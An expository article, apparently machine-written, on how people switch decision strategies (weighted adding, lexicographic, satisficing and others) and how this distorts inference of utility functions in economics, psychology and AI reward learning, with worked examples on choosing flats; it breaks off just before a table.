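# Inferring a person's utility function from observed choices when the person switches decision strategies

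## The problem, the terms and a worked example

Inferring a utility function from choices means working backward from what a person picks to what the person wants. Economists do this to estimate demand and to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. Psychologists do it to study how people value things, and engineers do it to teach AI systems what their users care about. All of them must assume something about how wants lead to choices. They usually assume that the person compares every option and picks the best, with some error.

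People often change how they choose. Someone looking for a flat may carefully compare rent, size and location one week, and the next week, with an agent waiting on the phone, simply take the cheaper of two flats. If an observer (the economist, psychologist or learning algorithm doing the inferring) treats the second choice as another careful comparison, the observer will overestimate how much the person cares about rent. The difference between the two weeks is the person's decision strategy, the step-by-step procedure that turns information about options into a choice, which economists often call a "decision rule". The choice depends on both what the person wants and which strategy they use, but the observer usually sees only the choice.

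### Utility and revealed preference

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that if a person prefers X to Y, X gets the larger number. In an ordinal utility function, only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preferences as 1, 20 and 500. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives two conditions that a person's ranking must meet before numbers can represent it. The person must be able to compare any two outcomes (completeness), and if they rank X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, they must rank X at least as high as Z (transitivity). In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter, and building one takes richer evidence, typically choices between lotteries. Neither kind measures pleasure, although economists before the twentieth century thought utility did.

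Most interesting choices are between options with several attributes, and there the utility function includes the weight of each attribute. The common form is a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are an option's scores on three attributes, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that add up to 1. The form is convenient but fairly restrictive, because it works only if the value of a good location, say, does not depend on how large the flat is.

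Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what a person prefers from what they choose. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes the standard case, in which a consumer buys one bundle of goods when another was also affordable, and the purchase reveals a preference for the first. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping talk of mental states. Economists have mostly declined to go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they kept the method and a consistency test called the weak axiom of revealed preference. A person passes the test if, having once picked X when Y was available, they never pick Y when X is also available.

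A person's choices can pass the consistency test without revealing the person's preferences. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, separate three assumptions that the standard approach combines: the person sees the same options the observer sees, the person's choices are consistent with maximising some ranking, and that ranking is the one the person holds in mind. Only the second concerns consistency between choices. In one of their examples, a decision maker receives the files of candidates A and B in alphabetical order, ignores their contents and takes the file on top. The observer records a preference for A. In another, a person follows a rule of thumb that happens to minimise the person's own utility. These choices are perfectly consistent, so a utility function fits them perfectly, but it ranks the options in the reverse of the person's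 own order.

### Allowing for error

People also choose inconsistently. Tversky (1969) observed in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that people repeatedly offered the same two options, x and y, often choose x on some occasions and y on others, with no sign that their tastes have changed. He therefore defined preference by frequency, so that a person prefers x to y if they choose x more than half the time.

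To turn utilities into frequencies, observers mostly use the logit model, which AI researchers call the Boltzmann or softmax model. It gives the probability that a person picks option i as

P(i) = exp(β·U(i)) / Σⱼ exp(β·U(j))

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options only the gap in utility matters. If the gap is 1.2, a person with β = 0 picks the better option half the time, a person with β = 1 about 77% of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 97% of the time. Better options win more often, not always, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

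The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) contrasts two accounts of where the randomness comes from. In the psychological account, which goes back to Luce's work of 1959, the act of choosing is itself random. In McFadden's account of 1974, people maximise utility without error, but the analyst cannot see everything that matters to them. True utility is then the part the analyst can model plus an unseen part. If the unseen parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the formula above follows exactly, and β is large when the unseen parts vary little. The mathematics is the same in both accounts, but the difference matters when inferring what a person wants, because people make mistakes only in the psychological account.

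The exponential form also follows from a condition on the odds. Suppose the odds between two options depend only on the gap in their utilities, regardless of the other options available, and write ψ(d) for the odds at gap d. The odds of a against b, times the odds of b against c, must equal the odds of a against c, so ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses Luce's argument to say how an artificial agent ought to choose. The condition is less reliable as a description of how people choose. If a second bus route closely resembles the first, it will draw far more riders from the first bus than from cars, which changes the odds between the first bus and the car.

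A more important limitation for strategy switching is that, with two options, the logit model never gives the lower-utility one a probability above one half. But a person who follows a shortcut can choose that option every time the same pair comes up, and no value of β reproduces this if the utilities are correct.

### Reward inference

Reward inference means learning from human behaviour the function an AI system should maximise. Its main form is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes a person's actions and infers a reward function, a utility function over situations and actions, that would explain them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relates the task to revealed preference and points out that the algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. The default is the Boltzmann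 model, which developers also use when they train language models on people's comparisons of two answers. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object that a single fixed rationality parameter, β, treats every lapse as uniform noise, although people's judgments go wrong systematically and more in some contexts than in others. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict the smoking very well and still fail to identify what the person values. Some researchers relax the default in other ways. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for instance, studies a person who is still finding out what is rewarding and whose estimates approach the truth over time.

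### Five decision strategies

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) describes ten decision strategies in enough detail for a computer to run them. Five of these, or close variants, appear throughout the literature.

A person who uses weighted adding multiplies each of an option's attribute values by its weight, adds the products and picks the option with the highest total. This maximises the weighted-sum utility function, so an observer who fits a logit model to weighted sums is assuming that the person uses weighted adding with some noise. A person who uses equal weighting adds the attribute values without weighting them and picks the option with the highest total.

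With the lexicographic strategy, the person picks the option that is best on the most important attribute and considers other attributes only to break ties. With elimination by aspects, the person also starts with the most important attribute, but drops every option that falls below a cutoff on it, then repeats this with the next attribute until one option is left.

Satisficing comes from Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, in which he doubted whether people could perform the computations that economists attributed to them. A person who satisfices looks at options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough on every attribute. In Simon's example, a homeowner regards $15,000 as acceptable and must answer each offer before seeing the next, so the house may sell for $16,000 even though a later buyer would have paid $25,000. The strategy also needs a rule for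 when no option is good enough. Payne and colleagues have the person pick at random, while Rubinstein and Salant have the person take the last option seen.

Psychologists call weighted adding and equal weighting compensatory strategies because a high score on one attribute makes up for a low score on another. Equal weighting trades attributes one for one, whatever the person's own weights are. The lexicographic strategy, elimination by aspects and satisficing do not trade attributes off. If a flat misses the cutoff on rent, no location can make up for it. Payne and colleagues consider it a major finding of decision research that the same person uses both kinds of strategy, depending on factors such as the number of options.

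A person who doesn't trade attributes off against each other can make choices that no utility function represents. Tversky shows this with a variant of the lexicographic strategy. Suppose three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 on intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 on experience. When comparing two applicants, the employer picks the more intelligent one if their intelligence scores differ by more than 1 point, and the more experienced one otherwise. The employer then prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third because of experience, but the third to the first because of intelligence. These preferences form a cycle, even though the employer used the same sensible rule for every comparison.

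Real people do this, at least under conditions designed to bring it out. Tversky offered students gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. Each gamble showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a sector of a disc, so small differences in chance were easy to ignore. Eight of 18 students leaned towards the expected pattern in a preliminary session and came back for five weekly sessions. Six of the eight made circular choices in the predicted direction, and for five of them the departure from transitivity was statistically significant. Because Tversky selected the students for this tendency, the results don't show how common it is, but they do show that it is stable and that people can be unaware of it. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

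### Two choices, one set of weights

Two ordinary choices are enough to create the problem for the observer, even if the person's preferences are not circular. Suppose a person judges flats on rent, size and location, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Higher scores are better, so a high score on rent means a cheap flat.

| Flat | Rent (0.5) | Size (0.3) | Location (0.2) | Weighted total | Plain total |
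|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7.5 | 24 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6.3 | 17 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 4 | 6.5 | 17 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6.0 | 20 |

Given time to use weighted adding, the person picks A over B (7.5 to 6.3) and C over D (6.5 to 6.0). Now suppose the person's weights stay the same but their strategy changes. When they have to choose between A and B in a hurry, they use the lexicographic strategy, compare only the rents and pick B. On another day, they use equal weighting to choose between C and D and pick D (20 to 17).

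An observer who assumes weighted adding tries to find weights that explain both choices. Picking B over A requires

8w₁ + 5w₂ + 4w₃ > 6w₁ + 9w₂ + 9w₃, which simplifies to 2w₁ > 4w₂ + 5w₃.

The right-hand side is at least 4(w₂ + w₃), and since the weights add up to 1, that equals 4(1 − w₁). So 2w₁ > 4 − 4w₁, and the weight on rent must be above 2/3. Picking D over C requires

4w₁ + 8w₂ + 8w₃ > 9w₁ + 4w₂ + 4w₃, which simplifies to 4(1 − w₁) > 5w₁,

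and the weight on rent must be below 4/9. No number is above 2/3 and below 4/9, so no weights fit. Nor would the observer have done well with only one of the choices. The true weight of 0.5 lies outside both ranges, and either choice taken alone leads to a false conclusion with no contradiction to give it away.

Fitting a logit model, which attributes the conflict between the two choices to random error, gives misleading estimates. With β fixed at 1, the weights that make the two choices most probable are about 0.45 on rent, 0.55 on size and nothing on location, which gets the most important attribute wrong. Estimating β as well gives a worse result, β = 0, which describes someone who always chooses at random, although this person never did. The utility gap in favour of B is 2w₁ − 4w₂ − 5w₃ and the gap in favour of D is −5w₁ + 4w₂ + 4w₃. These add up to −3w₁ − w₃, which is never positive,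 so weights that make one choice more likely than a coin toss make the other less likely by at least as much. Observing the same two choices a hundred times over would not change the estimate.

The observer could instead assume the person makes no errors and allow a more flexible utility function. Suppose the function adds ten points to the rent score if the size score is 5 or more, and ignores location. Flats A, B, C and D then score 16, 18, 9 and 14, which fits both choices, B over A and D over C. But the person has no special aversion to small flats and does care about location, and the function reverses their own ranking of both pairs. Checking the choices against the weak axiom would not reveal the mistake, because the two pairs have no flat in common and so cannot contradict each other.

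If the observer knows that the person chose B lexicographically, the choice shows only that rent ranks first, because rent is the only attribute on which B beats A. The weights could be 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, or 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the choice does not show whether size matters more than location. Rent has the largest weight in a third of all possible weightings, so a third remain possible. When the observer assumed weighted adding, the same choice seemed to leave less than a tenth, and the true weights were not among them.

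The choice of D over C reveals nothing about the person's weights, because D has the higher unweighted total and a person using equal weighting would choose it whatever their weights were. Satisficing doesn't reveal the weights either, since the person checks only whether an option meets every cutoff, not how important each attribute is. What elimination by aspects reveals depends on the cutoffs. With a cutoff of 5 on every attribute, the person chooses A over B regardless of the order in which they consider the attributes, because B fails on location and A passes on everything. With a cutoff of 7, the order matters, because A is eliminated first if the person starts with rent and B is eliminated first if they start with size.

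If the person had used weighted adding for both choices, an observer could have learned much more from the same two pairs. Choosing A over B would put the weight on rent below 5/7, and choosing C over D would put it above 4/9, a range that contains the true value. An observer who knows the strategies can infer only that rent matters most to the person from the hurried choice and the equal-weighting choice. The observer cannot tell whether the person would rather live in A or B, because weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 favour A, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 favour B, and both sets fit the two choices.

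In practice the observer doesn't know which strategy the person used, and the choices only partly reveal it. Choosing B over A rules out equal weighting, which gives B a total of 17 and A a total of 24. But choosing D over C could come from equal weighting, from a lexicographic strategy that puts size or location first, or from careful weighted adding by someone who cares less about rent.

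## How people's decision strategies change with the task

People switch strategies in partly predictable ways. Much of the evidence comes from a research programme that John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed during the 1980s. They start from the idea that every strategy can be judged by how much mental work it takes and how reliably it finds the option that is best for the person. Both depend on the choice at hand, so someone who wants good results for little work has to change strategy when the choice changes.

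In *Effort and Accuracy in Choice* (1984, published in *Management Science* in 1985), Johnson and Payne worked out how to measure the effort a decision strategy takes and the accuracy of its choices, and compared strategies by computer simulation. They then ran a larger simulation and two experiments with Bettman, which they described in a 1986 report on adaptive strategy selection that was published in a journal in 1988. Payne, Bettman and Johnson presented the whole account in their book *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993).

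### Counting mental work

To compare the effort that different strategies take, Johnson and Payne broke them down into elementary information processes, the small mental steps that make up any strategy. The main ones are reading a value, comparing two values, adding, multiplying, and eliminating an option or attribute. They measured a strategy's effort as the number of steps it needs for a given choice.

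The counts below are for the four flats from the earlier example, scored on rent, size and location. They follow the rules in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988).

With weighted adding, the person reads three weights and three scores for each flat, multiplies three times and adds twice. From the second flat on, the person also compares each new total with the best so far.

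With elimination by aspects and a cutoff of 6 on every attribute, the person first reads the three weights and makes two comparisons to find that rent matters most. They then read the cutoff for rent and the four rents, make four comparisons, and eliminate D, which scores 4. They set rent aside, which also counts as an elimination, then read the two remaining weights and compare them to find that size is next. They read the cutoff for size and the sizes of A, B and C, make three comparisons, and eliminate B and C, which score 5 and 4.

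| Step | Weighted adding | Elimination by aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 24 | 14 |
| Multiply | 12 | 0 |
| Add | 8 | 0 |
| Compare | 3 | 10 |
| Eliminate | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 47 | 28 |

Both strategies pick flat A, but elimination by aspects gets there in about 60% of the steps.

Bettman and colleagues tested whether the number of steps in a strategy matches the effort people make. They trained seven adults to use six strategies to choose between job candidates, with software that revealed each piece of information only when the strategy called for it. With four candidates and three attributes, participants took an average of 47.8 seconds using weighted adding and 17.6 seconds using elimination by aspects. The gap in time is wider than the gap in steps because some steps take longer than others. The researchers estimated that a multiplication takes 2.2 seconds and an addition 0.8.

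A model that gave each kind of step its own duration, and allowed for practice and differences between people, explained 84% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for a model that counted only the items read. For participants' own ratings of effort, the models explained 59% and 56% of the variation, respectively. The durations differed between people but hardly depended on the strategy. When participants could choose as they liked, the three who were relatively slow at arithmetic spread their attention less evenly over the information, as people do when they take shortcuts. Seven participants are too few for firm conclusions, and in the earlier trials they did not have to decide on weights, cutoffs or a strategy.

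### Scoring accuracy

The researchers scored a strategy by how far it improves on picking at random, compared with how far weighted adding does:

relative accuracy = (V(strategy) − V(random)) / (V(weighted adding) − V(random))

Here V is the weighted total of the option each method picks or, for random choice, the average weighted total of all the options. Weighted adding always scores 1, and random choice scores 0. For the four flats, weighted adding picks A, worth 7.5, and a random pick is worth 6.575 on average. The lexicographic strategy picks C, the cheapest flat, worth 6.5, so it scores −0.08, slightly worse than chance. A good shortcut can score badly on a single choice, so the researchers averaged over hundreds of choices.

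The options in Johnson and Payne's simulations were gambles. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so maximising expected value is weighted adding with probabilities as the weights. Johnson and Payne chose maximising expected value as their standard largely because it doesn't require knowing what a particular person values.

Johnson and Payne's results corrected Warren Thorngate's 1980 conclusion, drawn from an earlier simulation, that people can often choose well while ignoring probabilities. Thorngate's method of generating gambles tended to make all outcomes about equally likely. In simulations of that kind with four gambles to choose from, Johnson and Payne found that a rule that ignores probabilities scored 0.90 for accuracy, and a rule that looks only at the most likely outcome scored 0.75. When they made the probabilities more unequal,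 the first rule's score fell to 0.65 and the second's rose to 0.94, while the effort each rule required hardly changed. Raising the number of gambles from two to eight quadrupled the work of computing expected values, from 62 steps to 248, but hardly affected the accuracy of these two rules.

Task features, the properties of a choice situation that influence which strategy a person uses, include task variables and context variables. Task variables, such as the number of options and the time available, are general characteristics that do not depend on the particular values on offer. Context variables do depend on those values, and include how unequal the weights are and whether any option is dominated, meaning that another option is better on every attribute. The distinction matters because in the simulations task variables mainly changed effort, while context variables mainly changed accuracy.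 A person who cared only about saving effort would have little reason to respond to context variables, so a response to them suggests a concern for accuracy.

### Ten strategies against the clock

In the 1986 report, Payne and colleagues ran ten strategies on 200 random choices in each of 288 conditions. Besides the five strategies already described and random choice, they included Tversky's lexicographic variant, which treats near-equal values as ties, and a strategy that compares options in pairs and keeps the one that wins on more attributes. The last two start with elimination by aspects and switch to another strategy once three or fewer options remain.

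There were two, five or eight options, each with two, five or eight attributes. The attribute weights were either similar or very unequal, and the set either could or could not contain dominated options. The researchers also tried two cutoffs and set either no time limit or a limit of 150, 100 or 50 steps. Each move of attention from one item to the next counted as a step. Weighted adding needed 28 steps on average for the smallest choices and 400 for the largest, so a limit of 50 often stopped it early. When time ran out, weighted adding and equal weighting took the best option found so far, while the lexicographic strategy, elimination by aspects and satisficing picked at random from the options they had not yet eliminated.

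The table gives relative accuracy where dominated options were possible, averaged over the different numbers of options and attributes.

| Strategy | Steps needed, no limit | Similar weights, no limit | Similar weights, 50 steps | Unequal weights, no limit | Unequal weights, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 160 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Equal weighting | 85 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
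| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 87–88 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Satisficing | 49 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Without a time limit, a shortcut suited to the attribute weights can achieve about 90% of the benefit of weighted adding with roughly half the work or less. Equal weighting does well when the weights are similar, and the lexicographic strategy does well when one attribute matters much more than the rest. With similar weights, removing dominated options lowers the score of equal weighting from 0.89 to 0.41 and that of satisficing from 0.32 to 0.03, but barely lowers that of the lexicographic strategy.

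With only 50 steps, weighted adding does worse than equal weighting, the lexicographic strategy and elimination by aspects, with or without dominated options. Weighted adding evaluates each option fully before starting the next, so it may run out of steps before it reaches the later ones. The lexicographic strategy and elimination by aspects start by looking at every option on the most important attribute. The simulation treats all steps as equally long, but multiplication is slow, so weighted adding would probably do even worse under a real time limit.

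### Where people looked

Payne and colleagues then tested whether people adapt as the simulation suggests they should. They used Mouselab, a program that hides each probability and payoff behind an on-screen box that stays open only while the cursor is inside it. The program records which boxes a person opens, in what order and for how long, along with the final choice. Such records are process data, evidence about how a person made a choice.

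Sixteen Duke University undergraduates took part in the first experiment. Each made 40 choices, each time from a set of four gambles. Every gamble had four possible outcomes, paying between $0.01 and $9.99. In half of the sets the outcomes had similar probabilities, and in the other half they had very unequal ones. Every set appeared once without a time limit and once with a limit of 15 seconds. Students in a pilot study had taken about 50 seconds without a limit. The order was random, so each student kept switching between conditions. At the end, the experimenters drew one of the student's choices and played that gamble for real money.

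To describe the order of search, the researchers took the number of moves between boxes of the same option, subtracted the number of moves between boxes of the same attribute, and divided the result by the sum of the two numbers. The index is +1 for someone who always reads across an option, as in weighted adding, and −1 for someone who always compares options on one attribute at a time.

| Average per choice | No limit | 15 seconds | Similar probabilities | Unequal probabilities |
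|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 28.9 | 23.8 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Search index | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.37 |

Under time pressure, the students looked at less information, looked at it faster and concentrated somewhat more on the most likely outcome. The evidence that they also changed strategy is weaker. The search index moved in the predicted direction, but the shift narrowly missed the 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the analysis covered 640 separate decisions by only 16 people. The students did divide their time more unevenly between attributes, which fits a move towards shortcuts.

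The spread of the probabilities shifted the search index about four times as far as the time limit did. Unequal probabilities make it safer to concentrate on one outcome without making any of the strategies noticeably harder or easier to carry out, and the students seem to have responded to the added safety.

In the second experiment, ten other undergraduates made the same choices with a limit of 25 seconds. They too worked faster and opened fewer boxes, 23.2 instead of 37.3, but the limit had no effect on their search index. The spread of the probabilities again affected the index, moving it from 0.12 to −0.13. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under pressure first speed up, then restrict themselves to the most important information, and change strategy only if that is not enough. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two small groups.

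Practice also mattered. In the first half of the 15-second experiment, the time limit cut relative accuracy from 0.63 to 0.33. In the second half, it caused no loss (0.61 without the limit and 0.63 with it). An observer who pooled all 40 of a student's choices would mix those made while the student was still learning to cope with the limit with those made afterward.

### Tests with a right answer

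Later researchers applied these ideas to inference tasks, in which people use pieces of information, called cues, to judge which option scores higher on an objective measure, such as which company's shares will earn more. In these tasks, the lexicographic strategy with cues ranked by reliability is called take-the-best. Inference tasks have a correct answer, so the standard of accuracy no longer depends on anyone's tastes.

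In *Challenging some common beliefs*, Bröder and Newell (2008) review a decade of such work, much of it their own. Time pressure again led people to search less and to compare options one cue at a time. Across 11 conditions of a stock-market game, Bröder and colleagues varied how much a player would earn with take-the-best compared with weighted adding. More players used take-the-best when it earned more relative to weighted adding (a correlation of 0.83), but in every condition a good number used the less profitable strategy. Bröder and Newell add that people could produce the same results by using a single process and adjusting how much evidence they require.

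People are slower to abandon a strategy than to find one. In one experiment, the payoffs changed after 80 rounds so that a different strategy paid better, but most players kept their old one, and a hint about the change helped little. A person's strategy therefore depends partly on earlier choices, which an observer may not have seen.

Other results in the review challenge the idea that people take shortcuts to save effort. In a game in which take-the-best earned slightly more, 60% of undistracted players used it. Among players who also had to count the nines in a stream of digits, only 26% did, and the rest used compensatory strategies. If weighing several cues were the hard part, the distraction should have made take-the-best more common. Bröder and Newell conclude that working out which strategy suits the situation takes more mental capacity than carrying it out. They limit this conclusion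 to fairly simple choices with the information in view, since their tasks had at most three options and six cues, nearly all of them yes-or-no. When players had to recall the cues from memory, distraction did make take-the-best more common. Pachur (2022) disagrees even about information in view, reporting evidence that processing it can take enough effort to favour a noncompensatory strategy.

How quickly people can use a shortcut also depends on how the information is displayed. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) told participants to use either take-the-best or tallying, which picks the option that wins on more cues. The screen showed seven cues as coloured ticks and crosses, in a new order each time. Take-the-best needs fewer cues, but participants using it were slower because they had to find the right one. With a two-second limit, they often failed to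 follow the strategy, while those using tallying did about as well as before. In a second experiment, the result reversed when the display made the best cue easy to find and the ticks hard to add up. An observer therefore cannot assume that a rushed person looks at only one attribute, because they may well count ticks if the display makes it easy to see which option has more.

Even when information is free and there is no pressure, not everyone weighs all of it. In *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, participants could look at six cues for free and looked at 4.7 on average. In that study, weighted adding and take-the-best predicted different choices on 39% of trials, and weighted adding predicted the choice correctly on 60% of those.

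### Where the weights come from

All this evidence comes from the laboratory, mostly from small gambles or games on a screen that shows every value in a grid. Someone choosing a flat has to find the information, decide what counts as an attribute and cope with missing details. The differences Bobadilla-Suarez and Love found between two displays suggest that exact figures from the laboratory may not apply to the housing market.

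The accuracy scores for gambles also depend on the researchers' use of expected value as the standard. A student who takes a safe gamble over one with a slightly higher expected value loses points, even if the student dislikes risk and has weighed everything carefully. Payne and colleagues call expected value "at best only a first approximation to the optimal choice" because it ignores individual differences, so the score cannot show whether a particular student chose well. The broad ranking of strategies, however, does not require people to be indifferent to risk, since the strategies compared in much the same way when Johnson and Payne rescored their simulations with a utility function in which each extra dollar counts for a little less.

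A more serious difficulty for inferring a utility function is that these experiments supply the weights. The probabilities are on the screen, so the researchers know which attribute is most important, which option weighted adding would pick and how much worse a shortcut does. An observer outside the laboratory does not know the weights and is trying to infer them.

A shortcut can lead a person to good choices from which an observer learns little about their utility function. The lexicographic strategy scored 0.90 in the simulation with unequal weights, so a person who uses it loses little. But an observer can learn little more from their choices than which attribute they put first, as with the hurried choice of flat B.

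The observer also can't predict the strategy from the situation alone. The observer may be able to see the number of flats, the deadline, and that one flat is cheaper, larger and better located than another. But the students' search changed most clearly with the spread of the weights, and when someone is choosing a flat, the observer can't see that person's weights. Inferring them requires already knowing the strategy, because a person who compares only the rents may care far more about rent than anything else, or may be hurrying while the agent waits on the phone.

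## How a person settles on a strategy

To predict which strategy a person will use, an observer needs a selection rule. This rule maps task features to a strategy or to the probability of using each one. With a correct rule, the observer could use a deadline and a list of flats to calculate how likely the person was to compare only the rents. Psychologists first described the rule as weighing each strategy's benefits against its drawbacks, and later as something people learn from experience.

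### Weighing costs against benefits

Beach and Mitchell (1978), in *A Contingency Model for the Selection of Decision Strategies*, proposed that people want the strategy that takes the least investment and still gives a satisfactory solution. Which strategy that is depends on the problem, the surroundings and the person. Working from an earlier version of the model, Christensen-Szalanski and Beach (1977), in *A Mechanism for Decision Strategy Selection and Some Implications*, expressed the idea in terms that amount to a formula:

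net gain(s) = Uᵢ + P(s)·(U꜀ − Uᵢ) − C(s)

Here U꜀ is the utility of a correct decision, Uᵢ is the utility of an incorrect one, P(s) is the person's estimate of the chance that strategy s leads to the correct decision, and C(s) is the time, effort or money the strategy takes. The person uses the strategy with the largest net gain.

Only the difference between U꜀ and Uᵢ affects which strategy ranks first, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the choice. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach illustrate this with two ways of paying someone to make a decision. One plan pays $1,000 for a correct decision and nothing for an incorrect one. The other pays a $500 salary regardless, plus $500 for a correct decision. Suppose a careful strategy is right 90% of the time and costs the person the equivalent of $150, while a shortcut is right 70% of the time and costs $20. Under the first plan, the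 careful strategy is worth $750 and the shortcut $680. Under the second, they are worth $800 and $830, so the person takes the shortcut, even though a correct decision still brings in $1,000.

A deadline rules out strategies that take too long. If the person would otherwise have used one of those, they use the most accurate strategy they have time for, and raising the stakes further does not change which strategy they use.

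Early evidence for the model came largely from people's opinions about decisions. In *The Effect of Decision Task Characteristics on Decision Behavior*, Huffman (1978) gave 40 students eight imaginary business problems, such as which of two employees to lay off. On a 100-point scale, the students judged that important decisions needed more analysis than unimportant ones (67.5 against 60.4), and irreversible decisions more than reversible ones (66.6 against 61.2). But importance and irreversibility did not reliably affect how appropriate they rated each of three strategies. Huffman learned afterwards that many of the students considered a rule of thumb unsuitable for any business decision. Ratings like these show that people think important decisions deserve more analysis, but they don't show whether people actually analyze those decisions more.

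The larger problem is how anyone could carry out the weighing. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach believed that people only roughly consider the benefits and drawbacks, without consciously making all the computations. But even a rough comparison needs a method, and Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, points out that the person would have to select that method too, which could lead to an infinite regress. The weighing can also take more effort than it saves. To find out exactly how much they would lose by taking the cheapest of the four flats, a person has to know which flat has the highest weighted total. That takes all 47 steps of weighted adding, which is the work a shortcut is meant to avoid.

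### Learning from success and failure

People could avoid the regress by repeating what has worked. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, developed this idea into a theory called strategy selection learning. A person has an expectancy for each strategy, a positive number q that grows when the strategy pays off. The probability of using strategy i on choice t is its share of the total:

pₜ(i) = qₜ(i) / Σⱼ qₜ(j)

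After the choice, the person adds the payoff r to the expectancy of the strategy they used and leaves the others alone:

qₜ₊₁(i) = qₜ(i) + rₜ

A loss lowers the expectancy, but never below a small positive minimum. The initial expectancy of strategy i is the payoff for a correct answer, times the person's initial preference for i, times a number w that sets how slowly the person learns. The initial preferences add up to 1.

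Rieskamp fitted this rule to data from an experiment that Newell, Weston and Shanks published in 2003. In each of 180 trials, the 24 participants judged which of two shares would be more profitable. They could buy up to six cues at 1 penny each and earned 7 pence for a correct answer. Buying every cue left at most 1 penny, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average, so anyone who weighed costs and benefits beforehand should have bought few cues from the start. Rieskamp estimated that 14 of the 24 initially preferred weighted adding.

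The average estimates were 18 for w, 0.41 for the initial preference for take-the-best (the lexicographic strategy for cues) and 0.59 for weighted adding. A participant with these values starts with expectancies of about 52 for take-the-best and 74 for weighted adding. If take-the-best then earns 7 pence 20 times (ignoring the price of the cues), its expectancy rises to 192 and the probability of using it from 0.41 to 0.72. In the last third of the actual experiment, Newell and colleagues classified 11 participants as users of take-the-best and 9 as people who weighed the evidence. The initial preferences are less certain than the later behaviour because participants received feedback from the first answer on, and Rieskamp had to infer from the fitted rule what they would have done without it.

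Rieskamp and Otto's experiments tested this more directly. In the first, participants made 168 choices between two investments described by five yes-or-no attributes. Weighted adding earned more in one group and take-the-best earned more in the other, and each group gradually moved towards the strategy that earned it more. Across four experiments, the best-performing strategy also best predicted people's choices after enough practice. In three of the data sets, the learning rule assigned an average probability of 0.74 to 0.79 to the option the person chose, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

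But the rule includes no features of the task, so it describes someone who learns which strategy works best on average and then uses it more and more, whatever the next problem looks like. The students in the 1988 experiments changed how they searched from one gamble to the next without any feedback, which the rule cannot explain. Feedback is also scarce outside the laboratory. For example, someone who takes flat B rarely finds out what living in flat A would have been like.

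### Predicting how well a strategy will do

Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, combine the two approaches. In their account a person does compare costs and benefits, but with estimates learned from earlier problems. "Rational metareasoning" is a term from AI research for choosing which computations to carry out by what they are worth. The value of applying strategy s to a problem x, called the value of computation, is

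VOC(s, x) = E[U | s, x] − γ·E[T | s, x]

where U is the utility of the option the strategy picks, T is the time the strategy takes, and γ is what a unit of time is worth to the person. E stands for the expected value.

Nobody knows U and T before using the strategy, so the person predicts both from features they can see at a glance, such as the number of options or the range of payoffs. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the features f:

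E[U | s, x] ≈ Σₖ aₖ(s)·fₖ(x)  and  E[T | s, x] ≈ Σₖ bₖ(s)·fₖ(x)

After each problem, the person compares the result and the time taken with the predictions and adjusts the numbers a and b for the strategy they used. They learn γ from how much they have been earning per unit of time. Choosing a strategy requires computing only a few weighted sums, which Lieder and Griffiths suggest the brain could do within a fraction of a second. To choose, the person draws plausible values of a and b at random, in line with how uncertain they still are, and uses the strategy that looks best under those values. If they always used the strategy with the best estimates so far, they would never find out that another works better. The selection rule therefore gives each strategy a probability, which moves closer to 0 or 1 as the person gains experience.

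Suppose a person looking for a flat has learned that weighted adding takes 3 minutes per flat and finds the best one, while the lexicographic strategy takes 1 minute per flat and achieves 70% of the possible gain over a random pick. The table shows each strategy's value in four situations, with the possible gain and the person's time measured in the same units.

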